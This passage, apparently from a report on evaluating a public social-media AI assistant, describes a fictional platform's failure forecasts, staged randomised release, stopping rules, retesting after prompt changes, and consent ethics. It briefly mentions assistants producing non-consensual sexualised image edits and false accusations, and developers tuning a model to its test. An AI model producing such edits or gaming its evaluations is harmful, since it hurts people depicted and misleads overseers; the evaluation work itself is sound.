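Images also raise the question of consent. *UniSAFE* (2026) instructs its grader to compare the original picture with the edited one and judge the result "regardless of intent". This avoids guessing at motives, but it also ignores consent. Plaza's graders see who posted the photograph, who asked for the edit and whether anyone objected. If they can't tell whether the person pictured agreed to a sexualised edit, they assume not.

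The numbers from 0 to 3 also need definitions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity and only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. Plaza writes its definitions with moderators and victims' groups, and gives examples of each. If one group of graders consistently rates the same replies as more harmful than another group does, Plaza reports both groups' ratings, because an average would hide the disagreement.

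The audience rating describes harm to a typical reader, so the team also records how many people are likely to see each reply. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in distress. Two models each gave inadequate answers to 12.5% of prompts about suicide attempts, but the estimated potential harm from one was about 14 times that from the other, mostly because many more teenagers used it. The ratio is only illustrative because it depends on rough assumptions about usage.

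### Filing the forecasts

After people have checked everything the model grader flagged, Plaza has six serious failures in the 200,000 text requests and eight in the 20,000 image requests. That is 3 per 100,000 for text and 40 per 100,000 for images, so the forecast is

**serious failures per 100,000 replies = 3 + 37 × share of image requests**

Both counts are small. The 95% range is 1.1 to 6.5 per 100,000 for text and 17 to 79 for images. The last column of the table uses the upper end of each range.

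| Share of image requests | Forecast per 100,000 | Cautious forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| 20% | 10.4 | 21.0 |

Plaza's first claim allows up to 10 per 100,000. Nobody knows how popular image editing will be, and a surge like the one on X would push the rate above that limit. Plaza therefore caps edits at 4% of replies, which gives a forecast of 4.5 per 100,000 and a cautious forecast of 9.4.

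The team files the forecasts, grading rules and planned analysis with an outside body before release, so nobody can adjust them later to fit the results. It also files forecasts for milder failures, such as rudeness, because these failures happen often enough for the team to check the forecasts quickly.

### A trial with 1% of users

Plaza gives the assistant to a random 1% of users for four weeks, which should produce about 1,000 replies a day. It selects users at random because volunteers, though easier to recruit, might ask for different things than other users would.

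Meta chose a different kind of limited release for a similar assistant on Threads, its rival to X. In July 2026, Meta was still testing public replies in five countries, according to TuttoAndroid's *Meta AI sbarca nei DM di Threads* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* that Meta was reviewing feedback before expanding the test, and that users could mute the assistant or hide its replies under their own posts. Releasing an assistant by country limits how many people a failure can reach, but users elsewhere may behave differently.

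*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws 33 guidelines from fields with a longer history of randomised trials. The guidelines concern trials of how AI affects people's performance, but two are useful to Plaza. The company should keep the same model version throughout, and consider how users affect one another when deciding whom to randomise. Anyone can read the assistant's replies, so people outside the trial will see them too. A random sample of users is enough to measure the failure rate, but Plaza would have to randomise whole communities to find out whether the assistant makes threads more hostile.

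Plaza also has to decide when to stop the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria before the trial starts. It also warns against repeatedly checking a confidence interval designed for a single look, because with enough checks, chance alone will produce an alarming result. Plaza avoids this by setting a maximum number of serious failures for the whole trial. The count can only rise, so checking it every day doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm. The table shows how two such rules would work over 28,000 replies.

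| True rate per 100,000 | Expected serious failures | Chance of a pause at the third | Chance of a pause at the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (the forecast) | 1.3 | 13% | 1% |
| 10 (the limit) | 2.8 | 53% | 15% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 92% | 66% |
| 40 | 11.2 | 99.9% | 99% |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises choosing such rules by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of late detection. Plaza pauses at the third failure because a late pause would leave more people harmed, whereas a needless one would take a few days of review. It stops all image editing at once after a single sexualised image of a real person made without consent.

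If the forecast is right, the chance of no serious failures is still 28%. Even at the limit it is 6%, so a month without one proves little. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly treats a lack of reported incidents as an absence of evidence. The milder failures provide an earlier check. If Plaza forecast 84 rude replies and got 160, it replays the trial's threads to find out whether the test setup or the mix of requests caused the difference.

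In the next stage, 10% of users get the assistant for another four weeks. Plaza would then expect about 13 serious failures at the forecast rate and 28 at the limit, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart.

### Repeating the tests after changes

The results apply only to the system Plaza tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, settings, system prompt and grading rules, because small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Plaza also records the versions of its filters and publishing code.

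Repeating the full evaluation after every small fix would take too long. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests sorting changes by risk beforehand, and gives altered wording as an example of a low-impact change. Classifying wording changes that way could be a serious mistake for an assistant that posts in public. xAI blamed the July 2025 failure on a few lines of instructions, so Plaza treats any change to the system prompt as high risk.

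Every change triggers a short test with all past failures and 5,000 new threads. Even if the assistant fails on none of the new threads, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.06%, so the short test can catch a sudden collapse but not a small decline. A new model, tool or feature, or any change to the prompt, also requires the full set of tests and another limited release. Plaza draws new threads every month. If the assistant keeps improving on the old threads but not on the new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the test.

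### Cost, secrecy and the use of the public

The plan is expensive, mostly because of human labour. At a minute per reply, reading every reply in the 1% trial takes about 17 hours a day, or roughly 470 hours over four weeks. Expert advice can cost much less. Truong and colleagues paid their social workers $60 for an interview and $30 for checking the form, about $540 in total. A small platform could afford to run the plain requests for sexualised edits and a few thousand threads. It would have to make a weaker claim about frequency, but it also has fewer users who could be harmed.

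Plaza has good reasons to keep its threads and its most effective attack prompts secret, but it can publish its claims, grading rules, forecasts and failure counts without exposing anyone. An auditor working on Plaza's own servers could confirm that the team drew the sample as described.

Outsiders without such access are in a much weaker position, and Li and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict access to their data. Researchers can still collect public threads or test the assistant with photographs of consenting adults. Kempermann and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain detailed records of how people use very large platforms. This provision could help with a service the size of X, but it doesn't cover smaller platforms.

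The most serious objection to a trial is that it experiments on the public. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) mentions the risk of harm to users as a reason for simulating social media instead. But the simulations aren't accurate enough to replace a trial, and a full release without one would expose 100 times as many people to the same unknown failures. Plaza can tell trial users what they are taking part in, but people whom a reply discusses or depicts haven't agreed to take part.

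For images, Plaza can largely avoid the problem. During the 1% trial, the assistant edits only photographs from people who have opted in and confirmed that everyone shown agrees. A moderator reviews each of the roughly 40 edits a day before it appears. A blocked edit still counts as a failure, so Plaza learns about it without publishing it. The opt-in rule makes the trial less like the eventual release, because opted-in photographs may attract different requests.

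Text is harder, because nobody can get consent from everyone a thread might mention. If moderators read replies as they appear, they can remove a false accusation within minutes, and Plaza can notify the person it concerned, but some people will already have read it. Plaza should therefore run the trial only if its earlier tests have left a question that it can't settle without the public. It can use paid adults on a closed copy to test whether the system will undress a stranger in an image on request, so that question doesn't justify a public trial.
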